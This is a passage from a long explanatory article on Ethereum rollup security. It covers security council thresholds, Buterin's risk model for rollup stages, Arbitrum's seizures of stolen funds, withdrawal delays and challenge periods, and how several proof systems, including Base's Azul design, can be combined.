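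A higher threshold would give the proof system still more weight, but it would also make the council easier to block. The quorum-blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops the council from acting, is the number of members minus the threshold, plus one. In a council of 13, that is seven members at a threshold of seven and four at a threshold of ten.

Base's *Security Council* repeats Buterin's requirement that outsiders hold enough seats to block a quorum. In a council of eight that needs six signatures, the operator then has at most five seats and cannot act alone. With three seats, it can still stop the council from acting. Outsiders would need at least six seats to prevent that.

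Thresholds must also be consistent across all of a council's powers. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) explains that the 12 members of Arbitrum's council operated two multisigs until 2024. One could upgrade the contracts instantly with nine signatures. The other needed only seven, but its upgrades took 13 days, including two in which users could leave. The nine-signature multisig was supposed to stop a malicious upgrade by the other during the delay. But both had the same members, so if seven wanted the upgrade, only five remained to oppose it. The real threshold was therefore seven out of 12, or 58%.

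L2BEAT's new rule would have returned Arbitrum to Stage 0, but L2BEAT let it keep Stage 1 on the promise of a fix. The DAO could raise the lower threshold, give users more time to leave, or both. It chose to raise the threshold to nine, with a final vote of 188.6 million tokens to 77,000. This was the least risky choice because it required no contract upgrade.

### Paying members to do nothing

In January 2025, L2BEAT described a possible attack on OP Mainnet in which the Optimism Foundation restricts the proof system to itself and bribes four council members to let a false root through. The attack shows why it matters whether a council has to act to protect users. The foundation had a legitimate reason to hold the power to restrict the system, and had already used it in August 2024 because of bugs. But once the system is restricted, outsiders who recompute the accounts can see that a root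 is false but cannot challenge it, and the nine honest council members are one signature short of the ten they need to cancel it. A thief with the foundation's keys could have carried out the same attack.

The four bribed members don't have to sign anything. Kiepuszewski imagines offering somebody $10 million to lose their keys or take a long international flight, and argues that getting the same person to do something malicious is much harder. At that price, bribing four members would cost $40 million, much less than a large rollup holds. A signature is also a public record that identifies the signer. L2BEAT points out that when an Arbitrum council member doesn't vote, nobody can tell whether the member opposed the proposal or was unavailable. Likewise, nobody could tell whether a member who blamed a lost key had been bribed.

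When the proof system works, the contract rejects a false root without the council's help, so the attacker needs ten members to sign a malicious override. If someone outside the council can switch off the proof system, the attacker again needs only four members to stay away. The 75% rule fixed this weakness. L2BEAT's 2026 survey lists the power to disable OP Mainnet's open proof system among the council's powers, so switching it off should now take ten signatures.

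The foundation can still pause the chain, but this is a smaller power. The pause expires after six months, and the council can lift it sooner and revoke the foundation's right to pause. The foundation cannot pause again without the council's approval. If the foundation abused this power and four council members did not take part, users might have to wait up to six months for their withdrawals, but they would not lose their money.

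### When a council lowers the risk

Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, put numbers on the choice between trusting people and trusting code. His model makes four main assumptions:

- Each council member has a 10% chance of "breaking", independently of the others.
- A broken member both signs what is wrong and refuses to sign what is right.
- A Stage 0 rollup has a council of seven that can do anything with four signatures. A Stage 1 rollup has a council of eight that needs six.
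- There is only one proof system, and it fails with probability p.

At Stage 0, the proof system makes no difference because four of the seven members can always overrule it, so the rollup fails if at least four break. There are 35 ways to choose four members out of seven, so the chance that exactly four break is 35 × 0.1^4 × 0.9^3, or 0.255%. Adding the chances for five, six and seven gives a total of 0.2728%.

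A Stage 1 rollup can fail in two ways. First, six or more council members may break and force a wrong result even though the proofs are sound. The chance of this is about 0.0023%. Second, the proof system may fail, with probability p, when at least three members are broken, so the rest cannot gather the six signatures needed to correct it. The chance that at least three members are broken is 3.809%, so the total chance of failure is 3.809% of p, plus 0.0023%.

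At Stage 2, the council cannot help when the only proof system fails, so the rollup fails with probability p.

Buterin graphs the results but doesn't give the exact points at which the safest choice changes, which follow from his figures. Stage 1 and Stage 2 are equally risky when 0.03809p + 0.0000234 = p, which gives a p of about 0.0024%. Stage 0 and Stage 1 are equally risky when 0.03809p + 0.0000234 = 0.002728, which gives about 7.1%. Stage 1 is therefore safest when p is between these two values, Stage 2 when it is lower, and Stage 0 when it is higher.

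| Chance that the proof system fails (p) | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **0.27%** | 0.76% | 20% |
| 1% | 0.27% | **0.040%** | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | **0.0062%** | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | **0.001%** |

The council is most valuable in the middle rows. With a proof system that fails 1% of the time, it reduces the risk about 25-fold, because two unlikely failures must happen together. If the proof system is very bad, a simple majority is safer than requiring six signatures to repair it. If the proof system is nearly perfect, the small chance that six members turn dishonest becomes the main danger.

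The results depend heavily on the 10% failure rate for each member, which Buterin chose for illustration. If each member broke 20% of the time, Stage 1 would be best for p between about 0.15% and 16%. At 5%, the range would run from 0.00004% to 3.3%. Halving the members' failure rate lowers the value of p at which Stage 2 becomes best about 60-fold. The model also doesn't specify a time period. The failure rates for members and the proof system have to cover the same period, but members serve for a year, while a bug can last as long as the code does.

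The model also simplifies by treating a frozen rollup as being as bad as a robbed one. A member who has lost a key can't help with a repair, but won't sign a theft either. Suppose half of the broken members are absent and half are malicious. The chance that six or more sign a theft falls from 0.0023% to 0.00004%, while the chance that too few are available for a repair stays at 3.8%. Stage 1 would then remain the better choice until the proof system was about 60 times more reliable than Buterin's version requires.

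The model can also be applied to the two live councils, again with a 10% failure rate per member. Nine or more of Arbitrum's 12 members would break together about once in six million cases, and ten or more of OP Mainnet's 13 about once in 47 million. Too few members would be available to fix a faulty proof system in 2.6% of cases on Arbitrum and 3.4% on OP Mainnet. OP Mainnet's upgrades also need the foundation's signature. If the foundation also had a 10% chance of breaking, a repair by upgrade would be impossible about 13% of the time. Requiring its signature makes theft by upgrade even less likely, but it also makes the council's power to pause the chain on its own more important.

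### When the whole council fails at once

Odds of one in six million are not believable for any group of people because they assume that members fail independently. Buterin acknowledges that members could collude, or that someone could coerce or hack them all in the same way. Either would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause breaks several supposedly independent safeguards at once.

Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the whole council fails together, in addition to the independent failures. This figure is only an illustration, and neither it nor the calculation is Buterin's. The risk at Stage 1 becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × (0.03809p + 0.0000234). Setting this equal to p shows that Stage 2 is safer once p falls below about 0.11%, which is about 44 times the 0.0024% threshold when members fail independently.

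The switching point now hardly depends on how reliable the individual members are. It is 0.10% if each member fails 5% of the time and 0.11% if each fails 10% of the time. Adding more members of the same kind wouldn't change it much either. With Arbitrum's 12 members, it would still be about 0.10%. In practice, a rollup's team has to decide whether a flaw in the proof system is less likely than an event that makes the whole council fail.

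Buterin argues that common-mode failures make both Stage 1 and Stage 2 more attractive than his graph shows, and that Stage 0 is almost never justified. The arithmetic supports him on Stage 2, but for Stage 1 the result depends on who sits on the councils. If the same 0.1% applied to a Stage 0 council, the threshold between Stage 0 and Stage 1 would stay at p = 7.1%, because the common risk adds equally to both sides. But a small multisig of colleagues is surely easier to hack or coerce as a group than a council of outsiders. If the multisig had a 1% chance of failing as a group, Stage 1 would be safer for any p up to about 31%. The real gap may be even larger, since Kiepuszewski found it extremely hard to tell many of these small private multisigs apart from accounts with a single key.

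Buterin also argues that a rollup can combine several proof systems, which lowers p and lets a council at Stage 2 break ties between them. Since six members may not sign quickly enough in an emergency, he proposes that any single member could delay withdrawals for a week or two. This power would need a strict limit, because on his assumption there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight members is broken, and that member could use the delay to hold up honest withdrawals.

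Council members can fail together without conspiring. They often approve transactions that the rollup's team has prepared, and sometimes check them with the team's own instructions and software. If that software hides a malicious change, every member who relies on it will miss the change. L2BEAT values such tools because they make checking faster, but notes that members can't just trust the team to provide honest ones. In most councils, at least one person seems to examine each proposal in some depth. That person cannot block a transaction alone, but can warn the others before they sign.

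The same members may also sit on several councils. The Arbitrum Foundation reported with the 2025 election results that Gauntlet also served on the councils of Scroll and Polygon. Someone who broke into such a firm could gain control of its seats on several rollups' councils at once, though only one seat on each.

No attacker has yet taken over a security council. L2BEAT reports that the social engineering and malware often used against signers of ordinary multisigs have not worked on councils. But the record is short. If the existing councils had 15 years of service between them, and each had an 18% chance of being taken over in any year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no failure in that time. Such a record is too short to distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from one of 10%, and that difference is large enough to decide which stage is safest.

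### Councils that seize stolen money

The model covers only a council's response to faulty proofs, but a council can also use its power to upgrade contracts for other purposes. In April 2026, Arbitrum's council took 30,765.67 ETH, worth about $70 million, from an address that held the proceeds of a theft from Kelp DAO, the issuer of a token called rsETH. The thief had moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum One, where the proof system had worked correctly.

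The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (21 April 2026) explains how the council moved the stolen ETH. The members upgraded the Inbox, the contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum One, and added a function that could send a message in anyone's name. They used it to send a transaction that appeared to come from the thief and moved the ETH to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it. Then they restored the original contract. All of this happened in one indivisible operation, so nobody else could use the function. Arbitrum contributors had prepared the transaction, and the council checked it before signing.

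Most replies to the notice welcomed the result. Several people pointed out that the thief could have moved the money before a vote finished. In his reply, Robby Greenfield compared the council with the governance of Aave, a lending market that could not change its risk settings quickly enough during the same incident. Another person praised the arrangement because the council only froze the money and left the decision about releasing it to token holders.

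The objections were about what the council might do next. Greenfield pointed out that the council could impersonate any address, even though it had first used this power on a thief's. Others asked who may request such an action, and whether the authorities had done so in this case. The council had published no criteria. One reply described the council's authority as narrow, but only the action it chose was narrow, because with nine signatures it can change any of the chain's core contracts at any time.

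The money recovered by such seizures should be compared with the additional risk they create, for example by showing criminals and governments what the council can do, rather than with the whole risk of having a council. The council's power exists because of the proof system and would carry the same risk if it never touched a thief's money. The recovered money looks large even against the whole risk. If the rollup's contract held $5 billion, $70 million would equal the expected loss from a 1.4% chance of losing everything, which is more than many estimates of a council's risk.

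In May, the Arbitrum DAO voted 90.96% in favour of releasing the ETH to DeFi United, a group formed to limit the damage from the theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But a court order of 1 May had restricted the DAO from moving it, because people with past judgments related to North Korea had a claim to the money. So Kelp DAO's users had to compete for the recovered ETH with creditors who had nothing to do with the theft.

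The council intervened again in October, after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026) says no company can freeze ether, which is true on Ethereum itself, but nine people could do so on Arbitrum One. On 30 October, the council moved 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB tokens from the theft to a holding address, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum DAO Vote Could Return 8,426 ETH and 74.56 Million ARB*.

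Binance asked the DAO to return the money. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote, due to end on 4 December, passed its quorum of 150 million ARB with 160.6 million in favour. The proposal forbids the transfer while a court order blocks it, and an Abu Dhabi court's injunction had already named the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties that held stolen assets. Binance also agreed to cover the council members' legal costs and liabilities, without a cap or an end date. It would have little reason to do so unless the members, whose names are often public, faced a real risk of being sued.

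This weakens the protection that Kiepuszewski expects from a dispersed council. A court that wanted to force Arbitrum's council to move money would have to reach nine members, which may be impossible if they live in different countries. But a court, or someone making threats, would only have to deter four members to stop the council from acting. If members became afraid of lawsuits after a few contested seizures, some might also hesitate to sign an urgent repair of the proof system.

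L2BEAT prefers that the rollup's operator respond first to a theft. The operator can immediately pause the chain or refuse the thief's transactions, which gives the council time to examine the situation. Urgency makes members less careful, and an attacker could stage an emergency to rush them into signing a malicious transaction. However, a pause would not return any money, and Stage 1 requires it to expire. If the operator refuses the thief's transactions, the thief can still force one through Ethereum, and the council would have until it takes effect to decide whether to seize the funds.

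## How long should upgrades and withdrawals have to wait?

A longer wait gives people more time to stop a theft, but it also delays honest withdrawals and urgent repairs. Rollups use three kinds of wait: the challenge period for disputing a state root, the exit window before an upgrade, and the pause, a temporary stop that somebody orders when something looks wrong.

| | Challenge period | Exit window | Pause |
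|---|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Withdrawals that rely on a new root | An upgrade | Withdrawals, and on some rollups other transactions |
| What it guards against | A false root | Harmful new code | A bug or theft in progress |
| Length | At least 5 days at Stage 1 and 7 at Stage 2, with fraud proofs | At least 7 days at Stage 1 and 30 at Stage 2 | Until somebody lifts it or it expires |
| Who can cut it short | Whoever can upgrade the contracts | At Stage 1, the council; at Stage 2, nobody, unless the contracts detect a bug | Usually the council |

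None of these delays can replace another. A seven-day challenge period doesn't protect users if someone can replace the contract overnight, and a 30-day exit window doesn't stop a false root from becoming final within a week.

### Thirty days' notice and the urgent repair

If someone buys enough tokens to pass a harmful upgrade, an exit window gives users time to withdraw their money before it takes effect. The window also delays good upgrades, because the contracts have no way to distinguish a majority that intends to repair the code from one that intends to rob users. In the discussion under *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, one participant asked what would happen if a newly found bug let an attacker drain a rollup within days. Buterin replied, "Then we're screwed," and called this a risk that rollups have to take.

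The best compromise he could offer was to let people intervene only when several proof systems disagree. The Stage 2 exception for bugs that the contracts detect follows the same idea. L2BEAT gives the example of Polygon zkEVM, which goes into an emergency mode if someone submits two different valid proofs for the same transactions.

Suppose Mallory uses her missing equation to prove a false root. The operator can prove the true root from the same data, and the two proofs together show that the proof system is broken. But if the contract pays out as soon as it accepts a root, Mallory can empty it before the second proof arrives. Even a rollup with validity proofs therefore needs some delay on withdrawals for this exception to prevent a theft. The exception also doesn't cover bugs that produce no contradictory proofs, such as one in the contract that holds the deposits. Repairing those takes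 the full 30 days.

Notice is also useless if nobody spots the danger. In the forum discussion *Aztec Upgrade Training Wheels*, participants considered a case in which a vote had approved malicious code that nobody noticed. One pointed out that a 30-day delay would have helped only if something else had exposed the code in time.

### Forced transactions

If the operator supports a hostile upgrade, it can leave out Alice's withdrawal transaction for all 30 days, so an exit window can't protect her without forced transactions.

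To force a transaction, Alice sends it to a contract on Ethereum, which puts it in a queue. The operator must process the queue by a deadline, and a state root that leaves out an overdue transaction breaks the rollup's rules. zkSecurity's *Beyond L2s Maturity* adds that the rollup must process every queued transaction before an upgrade takes effect. The post summarises *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024), which zkSecurity wrote with Matter Labs, the company behind ZKsync. The paper describes a rollup in a formal language so that software can search for sequences of events in which a queued transaction never gets through. In its model, every new block must take a transaction from the queue, though the paper suggests that every three to five blocks would be more practical.

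Some queues give users much less protection. L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* describes rollups whose operator cannot skip individual transactions but can stop processing the whole queue. This discourages censoring one person, because everybody else's queued transactions stop too, but Alice still can't withdraw if the operator stops the queue. In January 2025, L2BEAT found that Starknet's operator could choose which queued messages to process, so the queue did not count as a forced-transaction mechanism.

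The deadline also uses up part of the exit window. According to L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases*, the maximum delay is 12 hours on chains that use Optimism's software and 24 hours on those that use Arbitrum's. If users get seven days' notice, a 24-hour delay leaves them six days to act. On Taiko, the operator may have to process a forced transaction only once every 255 batches, and a long queue can make the wait much longer, so users cannot be sure how much of the window they will have left.

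Fraud proofs can fail if an operator is allowed to hold back transactions for too long. Some chains settle on Arbitrum One instead of directly on Ethereum, and Arbitrum's operator could once delay each transaction by up to 24 hours. A dispute takes around 60 moves, each sent as a transaction, so L2BEAT calculated that a censored dispute could take 60 days, while the challenge period was only seven days. Arbitrum has since added a "censorship buffer" to deal with this.

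### What delay cost Aztec

Aztec, a rollup for private transactions, was not among the nine graded rollups counted earlier, but L2BEAT's page on it showed Stage 2 in October 2026. To reach that stage, Aztec Labs' *Alpha Upgrade is Ready for Proposal* set out a plan to raise the delay after a successful governance vote from seven days to 30. This would lengthen the whole upgrade process from 24 days to 47, including seven days for operators to signal support, three days before voting and seven days of voting.

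In March 2026, Aztec disclosed a critical flaw in the proof system of its current version, V4, that could let attackers steal users' funds. The Defiant's *Aztec Tells V4 Users to Withdraw Before June 25* (2026) reported that Aztec kept the details secret and planned to release the fix with V5 in July. But the fix had to go to a public vote, and publishing its code for the vote would reveal the flaw. Aztec therefore told users to withdraw before 25 June, when that process was due to begin.

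V5 took over on 14 July, 19 days after that date. This matches Aztec's timetable if the delay after the vote was two days, the figure L2BEAT's *Aztec Network* gave in October. A 30-day delay would have left the flaw public for four more weeks before V5 took over.

Aztec could use such a short delay and keep Stage 2 because a vote can no longer change the contracts that hold users' money. Governance gave up ownership of the rollup contract in June, according to The Defiant's *Aztec Reaches L2Beat Stage 2 After Governance Revokes Rollup Contract Ownership*. A vote can now only adopt a new version alongside the old one, so L2BEAT lists the exit window as unlimited. However, nobody can repair a version already running. On 7 August, Aztec disclosed another critical flaw, in V5, and two months later L2BEAT still listed the fix as planned for V6. Meanwhile, Aztec (2026) asked application teams to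 use whatever emergency controls they had to protect their users. V6 has since gone live.

To leave, users also need to get a transaction into a block. If Aztec's block producers censor them, one outsider, chosen at random about every three days, can produce blocks without the producers' approval. Candidates must deposit 332 million AZTEC tokens, worth about $4.7 million at the price in late June, and everyone else depends on one of them to include their withdrawal. This route makes users' money harder to freeze but somewhat easier to steal because, as Aztec Labs acknowledges, it skips the committee that normally re-checks transactions to guard against flaws in the circuits.

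### Why the challenge period was seven days

L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* explains that the seven-day challenge period is meant to let a rollup survive an attack by a majority of Ethereum's validators, rather than to give a dispute time to play out. Validators lock up ETH and vote on which blocks to accept. A majority can keep any transaction out by refusing to build on blocks that contain it. On Ethereum itself, a majority cannot steal coins from an account this way, because moving them takes the owner's signature. But on a rollup with fraud proofs, a majority could post a false root, block every challenge and take the deposits.

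The only remedy is a fork, in which honest users and validators switch to a version of Ethereum that excludes the censors. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five to organise the fork, and one to finish the dispute. The five days have some precedent, since Ethereum's fastest emergency fork took six days in 2016.

The attackers can censor intermittently. In many systems each side has its own clock, as in chess, and a dispute requires about 35 moves from the honest side. Delaying each move by about five hours uses up 175 hours, slightly more than the seven days on its clock. The community would have to recognise this pattern of short delays within the first day.

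It is doubtful that a fork would happen in time. One reply to L2BEAT noted that the fork after the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, took nearly a month. At a November developer meeting held by the L2 Interop Working Group (2025), several participants were sceptical of relying on a fork, and some suggested practising one. Another thought seven days was far too short if the real worry was a majority attack. Without a practice fork, nobody is likely to know whether a real one could happen in time.

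### Why L2BEAT now accepts five

Most users don't wait seven days, because they pay an intermediary who gives them the money immediately and waits in their place. Buterin argued in *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows* that cutting the wait to one or two days would reduce these intermediaries' capital costs by a factor of three to seven. He considered a majority attack about as extreme as the hacking of 75% of a security council, which Stage 1 rollups already cannot survive. For anything less, one day seemed enough to him. Ethereum's worst failure lasted about 12 hours, so a challenger who also lost eight hours to sleep would still have about four hours to respond.

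L2BEAT accepted the argument about majority attacks but not the one-day figure. Its April 2026 minimum for Stage 1 is five days, with one day for bribery and four for network trouble.

The first day covers attackers who pay block producers to leave out a challenge. For every block, they have to pay at least the tip that the challenger offers. Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so an attacker with $100 billion can keep out a transaction for a day only if its tip is below about $14 million ($100 billion ÷ 7,200). L2BEAT's *Cont*, an earlier discussion post, uses the same method to show that the tip needed against a $10 billion attacker is about $33 million if the challenge period is one hour, $1.39 million for a day and $200,000 for a week.

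The other four days are for attacks on the network and bugs in Ethereum's software. L2BEAT got this figure by multiplying the 12-hour worst case by eight. The multiplier is a judgement about how much worse a future failure could be, because nobody has studied such attacks systematically.

The bribery calculation also covers only one transaction. In an earlier post, L2BEAT assumed that the first successful challenge would automatically extend the period to seven days, but the April announcement doesn't require this. Without the extension, the honest side may have to make all 35 moves within the original period. L2BEAT estimated in 2025 that if 99% of block producers censored a transaction, getting it included with 99.99% certainty would take about three hours. At that rate, 35 moves would take roughly four and a half days, which would use up most of the time set aside for network failures.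 An attacker could also post many false roots at once, and challengers never get their tips back, even if they win. Five days is therefore a comfortable minimum for a system that settles a dispute with one or two transactions, but much less comfortable for one that needs dozens.

Critics of a shorter period also doubted that the benefits were worth the risk. At the November meeting, Greg Markou, whose firm Sprinter fronts money for such transfers, said his business needed a wait of hours, not a day. Others expected large savings, mainly when more money leaves a rollup than arrives. Ellie Davidson, another participant, argued that a long wait makes users less safe in practice because it drives them to bridges that they have to trust. But they were all discussing a cut to about one day. A cut from seven days to five would reduce the time that an intermediary's capital is tied up by only 29%,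 so it would bring little of the expected benefit.

Another objection is that rollups with short waits would have a reason to stay at Stage 1, since Stage 2 still requires seven days for fraud proofs. Buterin expects Stage 2 rollups to use faster proofs for ordinary withdrawals and fall back on the seven-day wait only when one of those proofs breaks. Base already does something similar at Stage 1. Since its Beryl upgrade, withdrawals take five days with one proof and one day if a TEE proof and a ZK proof support the same root, according to Base's *Transaction finality*.

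### Pauses that expire

A pause can freeze everyone's money, so Stage 1 requires each pause to expire, with a cooldown before another can begin, unless a minority of the council can lift it. On chains with Optimism's standard software, a pause lasts three months. OP Mainnet can be paused for up to six months by combining a pause of the whole group of chains with a pause of that chain alone.

What the pause stops also matters. Optimism's pause stops only withdrawals, so a borrower can still force through a transaction to rescue a loan. Scroll's original pause also blocked forced transactions, so users could do nothing on the rollup if the operator ignored them.

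Buterin suggested a more limited kind of pause, in which any one council member could delay withdrawals for a week or two. He later combined it with the shorter challenge period, so that withdrawals would normally take a day or two but any member could extend the wait to seven days or longer. This would help because a day is too little time to gather six signatures, or for a newcomer to check the software and risk a deposit of 3,600 ETH on a challenge.

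A developer known as Potuz objected that attackers who can censor a challenge can censor the council member too. Davidson replied that the member needs to get only one transaction through and needs no deposit. But as Potuz pointed out, the contract could just as well extend the period when the first challenge arrives, with no council involved. The contract might also detect the censorship itself. In 2023, Ed Felten, a co-founder of Offchain Labs, proposed a test that would report censorship if more than 34 of 688 consecutive block slots, a span of a little over two hours, were empty. Its designers abandoned it in 2024 because of a possible attack.

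One reply to Buterin proposed keeping a dishonest member from abusing the switch by letting two or three proof systems override that member if the systems all agreed on the root.

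## How can several proof systems decide together?

A contract that reads the output of several proof systems needs a rule for combining them. Compared with one prover, two provers can make theft a hundred times less likely if the contract requires both proofs, or about twice as likely if it accepts either.

### What each rule does to theft and freezing

Suppose each proof system has a 1% chance of a soundness failure, which lets an attacker prove a false root, and a 1% chance of a liveness failure, which prevents anyone from proving the true one. Suppose also that all these failures are independent. Nobody knows the real rates, but we can compare the rules by applying the same assumptions to each.

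If the contract requires both proofs, an attacker has to fool both systems, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. However, one broken prover then stops every withdrawal, and the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If the contract accepts either proof, a flaw in one system is enough for a theft (1.99%), and a freeze requires both provers to break (0.01%).

With three systems, the contract can require any two to agree, so an attacker has to fool at least two. The chance of fooling exactly two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.0297%, and the chance of fooling all three is 0.0001%, for a total of about 0.03%. The chance of a freeze is the same, because true roots get stuck only if at least two provers break.

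| Rule | Chance that a false root passes | Chance that true roots get stuck |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| All of three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of three proofs is the smallest arrangement that makes both thefts and freezes less likely than a single system does. It is still three times as likely to allow a theft as requiring both of two, and on these figures the two rules have the same expected loss when a freeze costs about 1% as much as a theft. If users only lose the interest on their money, a three-week freeze costs them about 0.3% at a 5% annual rate, so requiring both of two proofs is better as well as cheaper to run. A third system makes sense when freezes do more damage, for example by preventing borrowers from rescuing their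 loans, or by hitting a rollup whose contracts nobody can repair.

A weak third system also makes theft easier. Suppose a ZK prover and an optimistic system each have the usual 1% chance of a soundness failure, but the third system is a TEE with a 10% chance. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of a theft rises to 0.21%. That is seven times the chance with three systems at 1%, and 21 times the chance if the ZK prover and the optimistic system must both agree.

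The table treats each system as voting yes or no, but a prover can only supply a proof or fail to supply one. If the ZK proof is missing, the contract cannot distinguish a false root from a crashed prover. Designers therefore have to specify how long the contract waits for a missing proof and what may happen in the meantime.

### Buterin's two-of-three proposal

Buterin offered one answer in March 2025, in *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025). He proposed a two-of-three rule with one optimistic system, one ZK prover and one TEE, and argued that no other mix would meet three goals:

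1. In the normal case, the contract should accept a root immediately.
2. The rollup should meet the core rules of Stage 2. In particular, if the "trustless" systems (ZK and optimistic) work, then TEEs and security councils, which require trust in a manufacturer or a group of people, must not be able to override them.
3. The rollup should not depend too heavily on ZK proofs in the short term, because ZK systems still have many bugs and share code.

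To derive the mix, Buterin also counts the security council as a possible member. There are three seats, and any two can decide. The variables *zk*, *op*, *tee* and *sc* are the number of seats each kind of member holds, so they add up to three.

- Optimistic systems and councils are too slow for the first goal, so the fast members need two seats between them: *zk* + *tee* ≥ 2.
- The second goal means that TEEs and the council may not hold two seats between them: *tee* + *sc* < 2.
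- The third goal means that ZK systems may not hold two seats: *zk* < 2.

Since *zk* is at most 1, the first condition requires *tee* to be at least 1. The second condition then limits *tee* to exactly 1 and leaves the council with no seat. With one TEE, the first condition requires one ZK prover, so the last seat must go to an optimistic system. This is the only one of the 20 ways to fill three seats from four kinds of member that meets every condition. The table shows the nearest alternatives.

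| Mix | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Two ZK provers and a TEE | A bug that affects both ZK provers is enough to pass a false root |
| A ZK prover and two TEEs | The TEEs can overrule a correct ZK proof |
| A ZK prover, a TEE and the council | The TEE and the council can together overrule a correct ZK proof |
| A ZK prover, an optimistic system and the council | Only one member is fast, so every root has to wait |

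The result depends on goals that may change. If ZK provers became reliable enough to drop the third goal, two ZK provers and an optimistic system would qualify without a TEE. Buterin expects something like this, and hopes that work on verifying ZK systems will let rollups phase out TEEs within a few years.

Under his proposal, the outcome for a root depends on which systems support it:

| ZK proof | TEE proof | Optimistic dispute | Outcome |
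|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | The contract accepts the root at once |
| Yes | No | Clearly favours the root | The contract accepts it after seven days |
| No | Yes | Clearly favours the root | The contract accepts it after seven days |
| Only one of the two | | Goes against the root or settles nothing | The root does not pass |
| No | No | Any result | The root does not pass |

Suppose Mallory finds a missing equation in the ZK circuit and proves a false root. The TEE re-runs the transactions, gets a different result and does not sign hers. Her root then has to wait seven days, and anybody who recomputes the accounts can defeat it in a dispute. If the TEE's hardware breaks down instead, honest users have to wait a week. A failure in one system therefore causes a delay but no loss of money. If both the ZK prover and the TEE were flawed, the contract would accept the false root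 at once and Mallory could empty it before anybody objected.

The council has no seat, but Buterin would give it limited powers over the systems that do. It could replace the TEE's program immediately, since a dishonest council that controlled the TEE would still hold only one of the two seats it needed. Changes to the ZK or optimistic systems would have to wait 30 days. He also suggests that the council might repair a system immediately if that system had provably contradicted itself. His later essay on the stages adds that a Stage 2 council facing such a bug may only choose between the answers the proof systems have given.

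Buterin pairs ZK with an optimistic system because they work so differently that one attacker is unlikely to find bugs in both. He accepts an optimistic system that settles its disputes with ZK proofs, as long as the proofs come from a different ZK system. A false root then passes only if one ZK system proves something false and the other cannot prove the truth, which he considers much less likely than two systems both proving something false. If each failure were independent and had a 1% chance, the two cases would be equally likely, at 0.01% each, so his argument depends on soundness failures (proofs of false statements) tending to occur together.

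A second ZK proof also has to be worth the gas Ethereum charges to check it. Buterin suggests a shared service that would combine proofs from many applications into one, so they could split a single fee. He expects faster acceptance of roots to cut market makers' round trips between chains to an hour or less, which would lower their fees for fast withdrawals.

### How contradictory proofs reveal a bug

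A contract on Ethereum cannot check whether a root is right without re-running the transactions, but it can easily compare two roots. A rollup's rules allow only one result for a given starting root and list of transactions. If two proofs pass the contract's checks but give different results for the same starting root and transactions, at least one of them proves something false. The contract can act on this without identifying the bug or relying on a trusted party to report it.

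Polygon zkEVM's emergency mode is the early example, which L2BEAT cites in its Stage 2 rules. It needs only one proof system to reveal a bug, because a bug that lets an attacker prove a false root usually does not stop an honest prover from proving the true one.

Two ZK proofs of different roots show that the ZK system is broken. If a ZK proof and a TEE signature support different roots, one of the two systems is broken, but the contract can't determine which. It then needs a third system, a council to break the tie, or a fixed order of precedence.

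This kind of detection works only if somebody recomputes the accounts, notices the false root and pays for a second proof before the contract pays out. The method therefore needs a delay, as the earlier example of Mallory's withdrawal showed. The true root also has to be provable. If the engineers programmed a rule wrongly, both honest and dishonest provers will prove the wrong result, and no contradiction will appear.

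Someone who finds a soundness bug can also use it to trigger this kind of alarm and stop the rollup instead of robbing it, and might do so to profit from a fall in the price of its token. The contract's automatic response to a contradiction therefore has to do less harm than the theft it prevents.

### Who does what in Base's Azul design

Base introduced a two-prover design in May 2026, in an upgrade called Azul. Base's *Overview* gives the activation date as 28 May, but The Defiant's *Base Launches Azul Upgrade, Takes Step Toward Stage 2 Decentralization* describes the new proof system as live by 21 May. Base took the idea from Buterin's roadmap but left out the separate optimistic system. According to Base's announcement of the upgrade (Base, 2026), a root can pass with either a TEE proof or a ZK proof, and only the faster route requires both.

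Base's *Proof System* describes how a root normally reaches Ethereum, and L2BEAT's *Base Chain* gives the settings in use in October 2026:

1. The proposer, a service that posts roots, takes the next 600 blocks and asks for a TEE proof.
2. The TEE re-executes the blocks and signs the resulting root.
3. The proposer compares this root with its own copy of Base's accounts. It then posts the root to a contract on Ethereum, together with the proof, an intermediate root for every 30 blocks and a bond of 0.05 ETH.
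4. The contract checks the signature against a list of accepted signers and starts a waiting period. With one proof, this lasts five days.
5. Anybody can add a ZK proof of the same root. The wait then falls to one day.
6. Meanwhile, anybody can run a challenger, a program that recomputes the roots. If it finds a wrong one that only a TEE has signed, it can dispute the claim with a ZK proof. Base runs a challenger of its own as a backstop.
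7. If no dispute succeeds before the period ends, users can withdraw against the root.

Anyone can also post a root with a ZK proof alone, which protects users if Base's own machines stop working or deny them service. Only the signers on the list can use the TEE route.

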